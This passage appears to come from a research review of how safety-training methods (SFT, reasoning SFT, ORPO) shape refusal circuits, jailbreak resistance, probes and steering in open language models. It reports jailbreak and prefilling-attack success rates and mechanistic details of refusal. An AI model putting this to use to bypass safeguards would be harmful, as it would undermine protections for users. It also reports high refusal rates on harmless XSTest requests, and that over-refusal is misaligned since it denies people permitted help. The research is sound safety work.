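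Most studies of internal signals examine finished chat models, whose training differs in many ways. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) instead trained three base models themselves, using SFT, SFT on examples that reason about the request before deciding, and ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. The table gives attack success on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with several jailbreak styles, and refusals of harmless XSTest requests, both in percent.

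| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, attacks | Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | Gemma-2-9B, attacks | Gemma-2-9B, XSTest | Qwen3-8B, attacks | Qwen3-8B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 | 6.0 | 72.1 | 0.4 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| SFT | 34.3 | 59.6 | 31.0 | 36.0 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7 | 42.8 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| ORPO | 1.2 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO resisted attacks best, and its lead was larger on WildJailbreak, a harder set. The comparison is less controlled than the paper suggests. ORPO needs pairs of replies, so it trained on 11,179 examples built from a safety dataset, while the other methods used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety examples.

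In all three models, the refusal directions after SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction after reasoning training. To see which components affected refusal, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the output of one component at a time with its output from a different prompt. In Llama, one attention head had the largest effect after SFT, and it worked against refusing. After reasoning training, a late feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, had a large effect in favor of refusing. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several such blocks.

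This work uses "shallow" differently, to describe a refusal that depends on a few components. The experiments do not track refusal over the course of a reply, so they can't show which method affects later tokens. But they show that models with similar refusal rates can compute their refusals differently. Qwen3-8B reached 4.3% with reasoning training and 3.8% with ORPO, but in one case a late feed-forward block pushed strongly against refusing, and in the other the late blocks pushed toward it.

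Steering results also suggest that a model's recognition of harm doesn't always affect whether it refuses. In Gemma after reasoning training, steering in the layers where harmful and harmless requests differed most cut attack success by 18.8 points, compared with 5.8 points in the layers with the largest direct effect on refusal. In Llama, though, steering damaged general ability. After SFT, it cut accuracy on a set of knowledge questions from 35.5% to zero.

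### Reading a signal and using it

A probe can also find a signal that has little to do with harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token of the request. The probes were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data. But for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on one set of harmful questions recognized only 29% of those in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench. The probes also still flagged most requests when the researchers kept the phrasing but replaced the dangerous content with something harmless, such as making bread instead of a bomb. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

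This criticism applies only partly to *Any-Depth Alignment*, because its probes read the reply as well as the request and rarely flagged the harmless XSTest questions. It does apply to the probe in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, which scored AdvBench requests at 0.97 on average and differently worded unsafe requests at 0.49. The interventions in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* suggest that refusals can be superficial too, since models often reject harmful requests without deeper reasoning about why they are harmful.

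Steering is stronger evidence than probing, but if adding a large harm signal makes a model refuse, that only shows the model can respond to a signal of that size. The signal normally present may still be too weak to affect the response. The best evidence that models ordinarily use the signal comes from a weakened version of the forced opening, after which 41 of 70 harmful requests still led to a refusal. A stronger harm signal predicted refusal with an area under the curve of 0.63 to 0.72, which is better than chance, though the sample is small.

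Bach and colleagues' term "incomplete learning" can cover two gaps. The model may have no representation of harm at later positions, so that safety training would have to build one, or it may recognize harm there but not have learned to refuse in response. The evidence points more toward the second gap, which takes far fewer examples to close. Qi and colleagues' 256 recovery examples stopped most short prefilling attacks, and 700 examples repaired most of the damage in the DeepSeek models. So few examples would be unlikely to teach a model what harm is.

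Probes for harm at later positions could work because pretraining had already taught the model to recognize it. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports probes only for chat models, so it can't show whether safety training contributed to this recognition. Training the same probe on the matching base models would test this. If it worked equally well there, the recognition would come from pretraining, and safety training could have changed little at later positions even though the model recognizes harm there.
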